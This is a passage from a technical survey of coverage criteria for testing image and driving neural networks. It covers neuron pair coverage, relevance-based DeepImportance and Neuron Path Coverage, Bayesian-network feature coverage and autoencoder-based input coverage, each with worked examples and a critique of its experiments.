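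*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a neuron as detecting a concept if it activates for practically every example of it, and as separating the concept if it also stays off for everything else. A group of neurons can also do either jointly. If a neuron only detects its concept, the concept is absent when the neuron is off, but something else may have activated the neuron when it is on. To read all four on/off combinations of a pair correctly, both neurons have to separate their concepts. Naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly doesn't establish that it separates the concept.

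A suppressed neuron causes the most dangerous misreading. If glare switches off the pedestrian neuron, a picture of a pedestrian in glare gives (0, 1) for this pair. The table then records "glare without a pedestrian" as covered, although the picture shows a pedestrian whom the network may have missed. The tester could notice this only with a human label for the pedestrian. Scenario coverage already requires such labels, so where they exist, a tester could compare them with the neuron states for each image.

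Sometimes the chosen layer doesn't contain the feature at all. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes the next point a car should drive to. They trained a small classifier to detect a property of the scene from all the neurons in a late layer. For traffic in adjacent lanes, it did about as well as random guessing. They suggest that the network discards information its output doesn't need, and discards more of it in layers close to the output. Neuron k-activation uses such layers because high-level features appear there, but in this network a tester couldn't use any combination of the layer's neurons to check whether the test set included a car in the next lane.

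### Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity

Two of the 2018 metrics use saliency maps directly. They measure whether a network that detects an object relies on the right part of the picture, and how much of the object it relies on. Both need a human-drawn outline of the object. Cheng and colleagues calculate them as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the class it reports, for example "person".
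2. Move a covering patch across the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and record the probability of that class at each position. An object detector may draw several boxes, so use the highest probability among those that overlap the true box well.
3. Choose a threshold. Positions where the probability falls below it are hot.
4. Count the hot positions, the positions where the patch covers some of the object, and the positions that are both.

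interpretation precision = (hot positions on the object) / (all hot positions)

occlusion sensitivity = (hot positions on the object) / (all positions on the object)

In the paper's example, the map for a person has 9 hot positions, of which 5 lie on the person. Interpretation precision is 5/9, or 56%. The other 4 are in the surroundings, so the network recognises this person partly by what is nearby. The person takes up 30 positions, so occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, or 17%.

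Engineers want the precision to be high and the sensitivity to be low. Low sensitivity means there are few places where a small obstruction would hide the person from the network. But the five hot positions in the example are all on the head, so a signpost in front of the face could still make the network miss the person. Cheng and colleagues recommend checking where the hot positions are and, if the same part is hot in many images, testing the network with that part covered.

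They also computed a map for a real street photograph with a red car and a person in front of it. The network recognised the car mostly by the correct areas, but many of the hot positions for the person were elsewhere. For such cases they propose adding training images that show the object in different surroundings.

Both figures depend on the threshold. Suppose the network reports a person with a probability of 0.9 and no patch lowers this below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, no position is hot, and the precision is zero divided by zero. With a threshold of 0.95, every position is hot, and the precision is the share of the picture that the person occupies. The size of the patch also matters, because a larger patch touches the person from further away, so more positions count as on the object.

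The metrics also count only falls in probability, so a patch of glare that suppresses the detection affects neither figure.

Cheng and colleagues compute both metrics for the network's output, so the metrics don't show whether a neuron's name is accurate. A tester could adapt interpretation precision to check a name by recording the neuron's pre-activation z instead of the class probability. If covering the pedestrian lowers z for the "pedestrian" neuron and covering the background doesn't, the precision is high, which is some evidence that the name is accurate.

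### From proposal to use

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* contains formulas and small examples but no experiment that tests whether the metrics are useful. It doesn't show that a set of images with higher neuron k-activation exposes more errors, or that patterns of neurons correspond to scenes. Cheng and colleagues present a validated set of metrics as a future goal and mention a tool for evaluating the metrics in industrial projects.

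*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit in which the metrics are "partly integrated", and arranges them as evidence for a safety case. One of the paper's two worked examples proves properties of a network that selects which car to follow, and the other measures how noise and weather effects change the recognition of traffic signs. Neither example uses neuron combinations, but the toolkit's code repository has example notebooks that compute coverage for pairs of neurons and generate new tests for traffic signs and handwritten digits. Another notebook computes interpretation precision for an object detector.

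In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) report how two companies used the toolkit. One was developing a detector for pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels, and the other a classifier that looks for diabetic damage in retina photographs. Both skipped the toolkit's formal reasoning, partly because the developers had a limited understanding of their networks' features. So neither project had achieved neuron-to-feature traceability three years after it was proposed.

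The layer examined in the tunnel detector has 255 channels, which gives 129,540 cells for pairs. A single image would fill 32,385 of them (exactly 25%). Forty images filled 32,893 (25.39%), and 509 images filled 33,149 (25.58%). A channel that switches between on and off adds at least one cell for each of its 254 pairs. The 508 cells that the 40 images added to the single-image count are therefore possible only if exactly two channels switched, and the 764 that the 509 images added only if exactly three did. The other 252 channels were in the same state for every image.

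Sahu and colleagues conclude that very few neurons activated and that the developers could make the network smaller. The result is hard to use as a measure of the test images. Each channel has 32 by 52 positions, and for a related metric the researchers averaged the values at these positions into one number. If they did the same here, a distant pedestrian would hardly change the average, and hundreds of different tunnel scenes could produce the same pattern.

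The retina classifier shows how much pair coverage depends on the network, even when the tests stay the same. They measured it in a layer of 512 neurons at several stages of training. For photographs with signs of disease, coverage rose from 36% after the first round of training to 64% after the twentieth, then fell to 34% by round 110. They attribute the rise to the network learning features of the retina and the fall to its losing features left over from earlier training on ImageNet. By the end, only 88 of the 512 neurons were on for some of these photographs and off for others.

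They took the fall as a sign that the network had more neurons than it needed. Removing 74% of the network lowered its overall accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.9% and made it more than twice as fast. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%. Low coverage correctly suggested that the network could be smaller, though some of what they removed seems to have helped it classify diseased eyes, the cases the doctors care about most.

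Ma and colleagues tested whether filling the pair table helps to find errors in two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each of 50 images of digits, they used a solver to look for slight pixel changes that would produce a missing pair of neuron states. This produced misread versions of all 50 images, while 10,000 random alterations of each image produced none. However, they had chosen the 50 from images on which random testing had already failed, so random testing was certain to score zero. Only their own method used a solver, so its success may come from searching systematically rather than from targeting missing pairs.

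The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Ma and colleagues doubt that their solver could handle the number of neurons in practical networks, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also warns of heavy computation. The survey describes a later method that, like scenario coverage, goes back to using labels. It covers combinations of objects that appear together in an image.

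The pair table also gives every pair of neurons the same weight, whether the pair decides if the car brakes or has almost no effect on the output. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) therefore proposes counting combinations of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. Tests would have to produce every joint state of the two neurons and show how each state coincides with the third neuron being on or off. Ten random inputs reached 8.9% coverage on this criterion. The criterion partly accounts for the effect of neurons on the next layer, but it still gives every combination the same weight, however little the third neuron affects the output.

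## DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage

Two criteria count coverage only over the neurons that contribute most to the network's output, so testers can avoid working on neurons that hardly matter. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepImportance, a method whose criterion is Importance-Driven Coverage. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced Neuron Path Coverage. Both use layer-wise relevance propagation to measure each neuron's contribution and select the neurons.

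### Dividing the output among the neurons

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed the method to show which pixels count for a classification and which count against it. It starts with the output value, such as the score for "pedestrian", and treats this as the relevance of the output neuron. It then divides that relevance among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. The relevance of neuron i is

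Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ ] × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and the sum over h covers all the neurons that feed k. If neuron i supplied a third of k's weighted sum, it receives a third of k's relevance. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output, which is called the conservation property.

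In the smallest useful case, two neurons feed one output:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | (1 / 0.5) × 0.5 = 1 |
| Second | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.5 / 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second neuron is active but lowers the output, like neuron A in the six-neuron network. The gradient is 0.5 for the first neuron and −0.5 for the second, so by that measure they are equally influential per unit of activation. Relevance also depends on how active each neuron is, and the first is twice as active.

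The sign of the relevance can change again in earlier layers. If the second neuron gets its activation of 1 from two earlier neurons that contribute 1.5 and −0.5, those neurons receive relevances of −0.75 and 0.25. The neuron with 0.25 suppresses the second neuron, which counts against the output, so its overall effect is to support the output. Guided backpropagation discarded this kind of support in the street lamp example.

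Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation alone doesn't make a division meaningful. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives relevances of 0.33 and 0.17 in the small case. These also add up to 0.5, but the second neuron now seems to support the output. They define relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a list of "important" neurons depends partly on the rule.

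The rule also has to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 1 and −0.99, the inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99. Practical versions therefore add a small number ε to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives ε the same sign as the sum, so that the two can't cancel. Adding ε loses some relevance. With ε = 0.1, the small case gives 0.83 and −0.42, a total of 0.42 instead of 0.5.

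An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance. When shadow switches off the lane-stripe neuron from the earlier examples, that neuron receives zero relevance and passes zero down to the shadow neuron. Relevance can show that an active neuron lowers the output, but it doesn't show when one neuron has switched another off completely.

### Counting clusters instead of on-off states

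DeepImportance tracks only a few neurons in a layer but distinguishes several levels of activation for each, unlike the on-off count from fortiss and DENSO.

1. Run every training image through the network and calculate the relevance of each neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Add up each neuron's relevance over the training set and keep the m neurons with the highest totals.
3. Sort each of these neurons' activations on the training images into clusters of similar values.
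4. List every combination that takes one cluster from each neuron.
5. Assign each test image to the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations. Coverage is the fraction of combinations that receive at least one image.

For each neuron, the software tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. The score for one activation value is (B − A) / max(A, B), where A is its average distance from the other values in its own cluster and B is its average distance from the values in the nearest other cluster. For example, if the activations 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2 are split into a low pair and a high pair, then for the value 0, A is 0.2 and B is 1.1, so the score is 0.82. Since B requires a second cluster, every neuron gets at least two, even if its activations rise smoothly without any gap.

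In an invented example, the first of three important neurons has cluster centres at 0, 1 and 3, the second at 0 and 2, and the third at 0.5 and 1.5. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of cluster centres.

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | low, high, low |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | medium, low, high |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | high, low, high |
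| 4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | high, high, low |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | low, low, low |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | low, high, low |

Images 1 and 6 share a combination, so the six images reach 5 of the 12 combinations, or 41.7%. Because every image is assigned to its nearest combination, an image that drove the first neuron to 30, far beyond anything in training, would still count as "high", and the criterion can't detect that it is unusual.

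The number of combinations grows quickly with m. Gerasimou and colleagues calculate that the 84 neurons in one layer of a small digit classifier would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations with only two clusters per neuron. They use 6 to 12 neurons instead, which in their experiments gave 64 to 486 combinations for m = 6 and 4,096 to 69,984 for m = 12.

Importance-Driven Coverage selects neurons by their total relevance over the training set, which favours common scenes. A neuron with a relevance of 0.1 on every image ranks above one with a relevance of 5 on 1% of images and zero on the rest, because their averages are 0.1 and 0.05. If the second neuron responds to pedestrians at night, Importance-Driven Coverage may never track it, although a safety tester would probably want it included.

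Steering networks pose a further problem because their output is positive for one direction and negative for the other, so a neuron's contributions can cancel out. If a neuron contributes 0.3 in each left-hand bend and −0.3 in each right-hand bend, its signed total over equal numbers of both is zero, even though it helps to steer the car through all of them. Gerasimou and colleagues rank neurons by "cumulative relevance" but don't specify whether they remove the signs before adding.

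### Important neurons against random ones

Gerasimou and colleagues tested five networks. Three were small networks, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, that classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The fourth classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with an accuracy of 77.68%. The fifth was a DAVE-2 steering network, tested on 5,614 frames from the Udacity driving dataset. The team measured coverage in the layer just before the output, except when comparing layers.

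DeepImportance first tested whether its method finds neurons that matter. It used relevance propagation to find the most relevant 10% of pixels in each image, overwrote them, and measured how much the activations of the important neurons changed. It then repeated the measurement for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons (six, or eight for the driving network).

| Network | Random neurons | Important neurons |
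|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| LeNet-4 | 1.09 | 4.79 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.93 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 47.22 | 112.03 |
| DAVE-2 | 1.16 | 2.83 |

The activations of the important neurons changed 2.4 to 4.5 times as much as those of random neurons. Some difference was almost certain, because relevance propagation chose both the neurons and the pixels, and a pixel gets much of its relevance through relevant neurons. Relevance propagation also favours strongly active neurons, whose activations can drop more when their input disappears, so a comparison with the most active neurons would have been more informative. The experiment measures how the pixels affect the neurons, not how the neurons affect the output, so it doesn't establish that these neurons strongly influence the decision.

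### Noise in relevant and random pixels

Gerasimou and colleagues next tested whether the criterion gives higher coverage to test sets with meaningful variety. They made two noisy copies of each test set, one with noise in the most relevant 2% of pixels and the other with noise in an equal number of random pixels. They added each copy to the original set and measured coverage again. The table shows the results for m = 6, in per cent.

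| Network | Original tests | With noise in random pixels | With noise in relevant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6 | 38.0 | 38.8 |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4 | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| DAVE-2 | 19.1 | 26.0 | 28.5 |

Coverage was higher with noise in the relevant pixels in all 20 comparisons, covering every network and every value of m. This consistency suggests a small but real effect. In the table, only DAVE-2 shows a difference larger than the standard deviation over five runs. Random noise alone produced 73% to 89% of the increase.

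Most of the older criteria ranked the two sets the other way. For DAVE-2, neuron coverage was 66.7% with random noise and 64.7% with relevant noise. Gerasimou and colleagues write that this held for all the older criteria except on LeNet-1, but their table also shows exceptions on LeNet-5 and DAVE-2. These are for surprise coverage, which counts how many levels of unfamiliarity the tests reach relative to the training data.

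A road with noise on its lane markings is still the same road, although the DeepImportance paper calls the set with noise in relevant pixels "semantically diverse". The enlarged driving set contained no new scenes, yet its coverage rose from 19.1% to 28.5%. A tester who treated coverage as a measure of scene variety would have wrongly concluded that the tests covered many more situations.

The percentages also don't show how coarse the count is. If DAVE-2 had between 64 and 486 combinations for m = 6, then at 19.1% coverage the 5,614 frames fell into between 12 and 93 of them. Frames from very different stretches of road must often have counted as the same case. Raising m to 12 makes the count finer, but the same frames then cover 1.4% of the combinations. Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if m is the same, and even then the number of clusters may differ.

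### Inputs that fool the network

Gerasimou and colleagues also added adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations designed to make a network give a wrong answer. They report results for the three digit classifiers and four methods of attack. Again for m = 6, in per cent:

| Test set | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6 | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| With ordinary noise | 36.3 | 62.0 | 48.1 |
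| With Carlini–Wagner examples | 37.9 | 62.8 | 49.8 |
| With the other three attacks | 41.0 to 43.2 | 64.7 to 66.5 | 49.8 to 51.6 |

All four attacks raised coverage by more than ordinary noise did. From this, Gerasimou and colleagues conclude that the criterion is effective in detecting misbehaviour. But coverage rose when the researchers added inputs that the attacks had already found to cause wrong answers. This doesn't show that a tester who targets uncovered combinations will find new faults. The size of the increase also doesn't distinguish very well between inputs the networks classify correctly and those they get wrong. On LeNet-4, coverage was 62.8% with the Carlini–Wagner examples and 62.0% with ordinary noise, although the networks classified 97.4% of the noisy images correctly.

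Gerasimou and colleagues also report a positive correlation with existing criteria, since most of these rose when the test sets included adversarial examples. They give no correlation coefficient, and some criteria barely changed. For example, neuron coverage of LeNet-1 was 23.8% for all six test sets. Agreement with the existing criteria would also be weak support for the method, because its main justification is that those criteria measure the wrong thing.

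Finally, they compared layers in LeNet-5. Coverage of the original tests rose from 12.5% in the first convolutional layer to 31.0% in the second and 37.0% in the first fully connected layer, then fell to 35.8% in the next. They take the rise as confirmation that deeper layers extract more meaningful features. There may be a simpler explanation, because neurons with fewer clusters produce fewer combinations, which are easier to cover, and the paper doesn't give the number of combinations for each layer.

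The last of these figures is also hard to reconcile with the main results. It seems to be for the same layer, tests and m as the 47.0% for LeNet-5 in the earlier tables. The paper doesn't explain the 11-point discrepancy, which is larger than any effect of relevant noise it reports.

### Building paths from relevant neurons

DeepImportance measures coverage in one layer. Xie and colleagues argue that a network's decision depends on all its layers, and that testers should count something closer to the paths through an ordinary program. To build what they call an image's critical decision path, they rank the neurons in each layer by relevance and select the highest until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output.

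For example, take a layer with relevances of 5, 4, 3, 1 and −3, and an output of 10. With α = 0.8, the total has to exceed 8, so the first two neurons are enough. The path is a list of neurons for each layer, not a chain of connections. The neuron with −3 cannot be on the path because the definition includes only neurons with positive relevance. If glare activates a neuron that lowers the score for "pedestrian", that neuron will not appear on any path for "pedestrian", however strong its effect.

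Xie and colleagues then summarise the training images of each predicted class. They sort the paths into k clusters and merge each cluster into an abstract path, which contains the neurons that occur in more than a fraction β of its paths. One version of the criterion, called structure-based, compares a test image with these abstract paths:

similarity in a layer = (neurons on both paths) / (neurons on at least one path)

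If the image's path has neurons A, B and C in a layer and the abstract path has B, C, D and E, they share two of the five neurons, so the similarity is 0.4. For every layer of every abstract path, the researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal buckets and count how many the tests fill. A network with 10 classes, 4 clusters per class and 5 layers would have 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 buckets. One image fills 20 of them, one for each layer of the four abstract paths in its predicted class.

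Many buckets can be impossible to fill. If a layer has ten neurons and the abstract path uses four of them, the similarity can take only 22 different values above zero, so at least 178 of that layer's 200 buckets will stay empty no matter which images are tested.

In each cluster, the activation-based version finds the training image whose path is most similar to the test image's. It then measures the distance between the two images' activations along the abstract path and sorts these distances into buckets.

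### Switching off the paths

Xie and colleagues tested the paths more directly than Gerasimou and colleagues tested their important neurons. They set the neurons on an image's path to zero and recorded whether the predicted class changed. Then they restored these neurons and set all the others to zero. The table gives the results on training images, in per cent, for the values of α they later used.

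| Network and images | Neurons on the path | Predictions changed without the path | Predictions changed without the other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8 | 95.8 | 1.9 |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9 | 100 | 0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet, photographed house numbers | 23.0 | 100 | 2.1 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1 | 99.3 | 12.5 |

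In every network, more neurons lie off the path than on it, yet removing the off-path neurons changed far fewer predictions. This is good evidence that the path neurons support the prediction. But the contrast is partly due to the paths leaving out negative relevance. Removing a path removes neurons that support the prediction and keeps those that count against it, while removing the other neurons also removes those that count against it. The result therefore shows only that the network can reach the same answer without the off-path neurons, not that they are unimportant.

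A finer test divided each path into fifths by relevance. Switching off the top fifth changed 97.94% of VGG16's predictions on CIFAR-10, but only 9.13% of the twelve-layer network's predictions on the same kind of image. The twelve-layer network's decisions apparently depend on many neurons that can substitute for one another. This is a problem for DeepImportance, because a list of the top 6 or 12 neurons could omit most of what determines such a network's output.

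The merged paths, which give each cluster one fixed list of neurons, also strongly affected predictions. Switching off these neurons, 5.4% of the total, changed 98.2% of predictions in the twelve-layer network. The clusters also seem to separate different ways of reaching the same answer. In the MNIST network, paths from different clusters of the same digit had an average similarity of 0.381, about the same as paths for different digits (0.391). Some clusters made visual sense, such as one of fours that resembled nines. For the ImageNet network, however, clustering didn't make the groups more uniform, with an average similarity of 0.549 within a class and 0.546 within a cluster. Its photographs were the most varied in the study, and road scenes are probably more like them than like digits.

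### Errors and evenly spread predictions

To test whether coverage responds to errors, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified ones. Keeping the set the same size is better than adding images, which can only raise coverage. In most cases, both versions of Neuron Path Coverage rose as the share of errors grew. Importance-Driven Coverage, which the researchers reimplemented with m = 12, rose less steadily.

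However, they divide each criterion's changes by its own range before plotting them, so a criterion that rose from 10.0% to 10.1% could produce the same curve as one that rose from 10% to 20%. The plots show whether coverage rises steadily but not whether the rise is large enough for a tester to notice.

Another experiment compared coverage with output impartiality, a measure of how evenly a test set's predictions are spread over the classes. For test sets of 500 images, the average correlation was 0.871 for the structure-based version and 0.227 for Importance-Driven Coverage. Some of this advantage comes from how the structure-based version is defined. Each image fills buckets only for its predicted class, so if a network with ten classes labels every test image "dog", coverage can't exceed 10%. Importance-Driven Coverage isn't divided by class. A tester who wants evenly spread predictions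 could also count the predictions for each class directly.

Neuron Path Coverage takes longer to compute than Importance-Driven Coverage, but not prohibitively so. For 1,000 images on the ImageNet network, the structure-based version took 120 seconds and the activation-based version took 203, compared with 13 for Importance-Driven Coverage. These times exclude the one-off analysis of the training images.

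Xie and colleagues restrict their criterion to classifiers because, they say, relevance propagation doesn't support regression (predicting a number, such as a steering angle). Gerasimou and colleagues had already applied it to a network that predicts steering angles. The arithmetic works for any output value, but the result is harder to interpret for regression. Bach and colleagues assume that an output of zero means maximum uncertainty about whether something is present, but a steering angle of zero usually means that the road is straight, and the network may be quite certain. Neuron Path Coverage also needs a predicted class to choose its abstract paths, so a tester would have to divide the angles into classes such as left, straight and right.

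*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a 2025 successor, Markov Chain Coverage, which it classes as suitable for regression too. This criterion treats the decision paths as sequences of transitions between states and measures how much the transitions differ between the test data and the training data. Like Neuron Path Coverage, it then groups these differences into buckets and counts the buckets.

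### From an uncovered combination to a scene

Relevance identifies neurons that matter to the output, but not what in the scene activates them. Gerasimou and colleagues write that their clusters "correspond to semantically different features of each neuron", but they don't test this in their experiments. Each cluster is a range of activation values, so if a neuron responds to lane markings, its medium cluster might contain activations from worn markings, distant ones, half-hidden ones and some kerbs.

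In the example with 12 combinations, no image produced "medium, high, high". To find a photograph that fills this gap, a tester would need to know what each of the three levels means. The tester could describe each level from the training images in its cluster and check the descriptions by occlusion. Limiting the count to the most important neurons helps, because a tester can examine 6 or 12 neurons by hand but not several hundred.

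A combination of clusters may also be uncovered because no real scene can produce it, as with pairs of neuron states. A low-activation cluster is as ambiguous as an "off" state, since a pedestrian neuron may be low because no pedestrian is there or because glare suppressed it. Relevance doesn't resolve this, because an inactive neuron receives zero relevance in both cases.

Neuron Path Coverage gives the tester even less information about what kind of image is missing. An empty bucket might mean that no test image had a similarity between 0.395 and 0.4 to the second abstract path for "dog" in the third layer. An image could reach that value by sharing neurons B and C with the path, or by sharing D and E, so the tester can't tell from the empty bucket which neurons the missing image should activate, let alone what it should show.

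## Bayesian-network and latent-feature coverage

The criteria described so far count neurons, alone or in groups. To infer from them which scenes the tests cover, a tester has to assume that each neuron represents one feature. This assumption fails for polysemantic neurons and for features spread over many neurons. Two other criteria extract features first and count those instead. A criterion from 2021 extracts them from the activations of the network under test, while one from 2023 uses a second network that learns to compress the images.

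### Turning a layer into a few features

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, summarise a trained network as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables, each with a table showing how likely its values are given the values of the variables that feed into it. Each variable in their graph is a feature of one layer. They build the graph in four steps.

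1. Run the training images through the network and record the pre-activations in each chosen layer.
2. Find a few weighted sums of these pre-activations that summarise the layer. Each sum is a feature. One method, principal component analysis, takes the sum that varies most across the images, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Another, independent component analysis, looks for sums that are statistically independent.
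3. Divide each feature's range into intervals. They can have equal widths, hold equal numbers of training images, or have borders at values that few training images produce. An extended version adds an open interval at each end for values beyond the training range.
4. Connect every feature to every feature in the next layer, and fill in the tables by counting how often the images produce each combination.

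The sums use pre-activations, so they can distinguish pictures that switch off the same neuron. For example, a feature that gives a large weight to the lane-stripe neuron from the occlusion examples could put a shaded stripe (z = −0.3) and deep shadow with no stripe (z = −3.5) in different intervals.

Berthier and colleagues call their coverage semantic because it counts features instead of neurons, but they don't test whether the features match anything a person could name. Principal component analysis picks the weighted sums of neuron activations that vary most, and on road pictures one such sum might combine brightness, traffic and road width. Zhou and colleagues found that random mixtures of neurons matched fewer named concepts than single neurons did. The mixtures from principal component analysis aren't random, so they may match more concepts than random ones do, but that would need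 its own test.

### Coverage of features and of their dependences

The first of the two coverage figures considers each feature separately:

feature coverage = average over all features of (intervals with probability ≥ ε) / (all intervals of that feature)

The probability is the share of test images that fall in the interval, and ε is a small threshold. The second measure, feature-dependence coverage, concerns neighbouring layers. For each feature after the first layer, the tester lists every pairing of one of its intervals with a combination of intervals in the previous layer. A pairing counts as covered if the feature's interval has a probability of at least ε among the images with that combination. It also counts as covered if the tests hardly ever reach the feature's interval, because feature coverage already penalises that gap.

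In Berthier and colleagues' example, three layers have two features each, and every feature has two intervals. Each of the four features in the second and third layers has a table with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. The tests reach every interval, so feature coverage is 100%. Two of the four tables each have one uncovered entry, so dependence coverage is (8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16, or 94%. Real tables can be much larger. With five intervals per feature and five features in the earlier layer, a single table has 5⁶ = 15,625 entries.

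Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They were criticising a different criterion, which measures how widely activations spread, but the requirements are reasonable for any coverage figure. Bayesian-network coverage meets the last two, but it can fall when a tester adds tests.

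Suppose the first layer has two features and the second has one, each with a low and a high interval. The existing tests produce all four combinations of intervals in the first layer but only the low interval in the second. Feature coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 83%, and dependence coverage is 100%, because the four pairings with the unreached interval count as covered. Adding one image that reaches the high interval raises feature coverage to 100%, if ε is small enough for one image to count. But three of the four pairings with that interval are now uncovered, so dependence coverage falls to 5/8. Berthier and colleagues multiply the two figures, so the combined score falls from 83% to 62.5% even though the new image reaches an interval that no earlier image reached.

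### Generating images for missing intervals

To fill a gap in feature coverage, Berthier and colleagues extended DeepConcolic, a tool that alternates between running a network and solving equations that describe it.

1. Choose an interval that the tests rarely reach.
2. Choose an existing test image whose feature value is close to that interval.
3. Use linear programming to find a new image that should fall in the interval while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.
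4. Run the new image through the network. Keep it if it is close enough to the original and, in one version, only if it moves the feature towards the target.
5. If the network gives the new image a different label, record it as an adversarial example. Otherwise, make it available as a starting point for later rounds.
6. Update the probability tables and repeat.

The solver often misses its target. Its constraints require a ReLU's output to be at least zero and at least the pre-activation, but don't force it to equal the larger of the two. The small set of features also leaves out much of what happens in the layer. Berthier and colleagues found that holding the other features at their original values brought the new images closer to the target in a network without pooling, but barely helped in a network with pooling.

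The experiments used two small classifiers of handwritten digits and started with 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images. Runs lasted up to 100 rounds, and between 10% and 60% of the rounds produced a new test. Feature coverage rose in jumps separated by long plateaus. The two methods of extracting features gave similar results. Many runs aimed at dependence coverage stopped early, in some cases because that coverage had reached 100% even though the tests still missed some intervals.

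The runs found adversarial examples, mostly in the first 30 to 40 rounds and mostly with the extended version that adds intervals beyond the training range. This suggests that testing unusual feature values is a good way to find errors. But the paper doesn't compare the number of errors with how many random changes or another criterion would have found for the same effort, so the results don't show whether the method's coverage figures help to find more errors.

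### Learning features from the images alone

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, calculate coverage without using the tested network. They train a variational autoencoder on the same images. Its encoder describes an image with a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder redraws the image from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and pushes each latent variable towards a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

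To measure coverage, Dola and colleagues first reject test images that a separate detector considers unlike the training data. They encode the others, ignore latent variables that hardly change from image to image, and divide each remaining one into intervals that are equally likely under the bell curve. They then count t-way combinations, meaning joint states of t latent variables:

t-way coverage = (combinations that at least one test produces) / (all feasible combinations)

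With k latent variables divided into p intervals each, t-way coverage has at most C(k, t) · pᵗ combinations to cover. Neuron k-activation, the metric from fortiss and DENSO, counts combinations in the same way, but uses neurons instead of latent variables and two states instead of p intervals. Adding a test can never lower t-way coverage, because a combination stays covered once a single image has covered it.

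Dola and colleagues illustrate the procedure with dSprites, a set of artificial images of white shapes on black. Their autoencoder has five useful latent variables, each divided into four intervals, which gives 20 one-way values. Of four test images, the detector rejects one that is completely black. The other three produce 11 of the 20 values, so coverage is 55%. The decoder can then generate images for the missing values, and two are enough to raise coverage to 100%.

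One-way coverage does not measure combinations of feature values. Suppose an autoencoder for road pictures has three latent variables that happen to correspond to light (dark, medium, bright), road direction (left, straight, right) and distance to the car ahead (near, middle, far). A tester has three pictures: one dark, left and near; one medium, straight and middle; and one bright, right and far.

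| t | Combinations | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 11% |

Every value has occurred, but no picture shows a straight road in the dark.

### Infeasible combinations

Unlike neuron k-activation, Input Distribution Coverage tries to remove impossible combinations from the total. If several latent variables follow independent bell curves, almost all images lie in a shell around the origin of the latent space. In the dSprites example, which has five latent variables, 99.99% of images lie between 0.25 and 5.22 units from the origin. Dola and colleagues exclude combinations that cannot occur anywhere in this shell.

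However, this correction excludes nothing in their main experiments, which use three-way combinations and 20 intervals per latent variable. The outermost interval starts at 1.645, so even a combination of three outermost intervals includes points only 2.85 units from the origin, well within the outer limit. The inner limit excludes nothing either, because the remaining latent variables can take values that place the point far enough out. A combination can therefore count as feasible even if no real scene produces it. Dola and colleagues mention a related case in which one latent variable for clothing images never reaches its outer intervals, making 100% coverage impossible.

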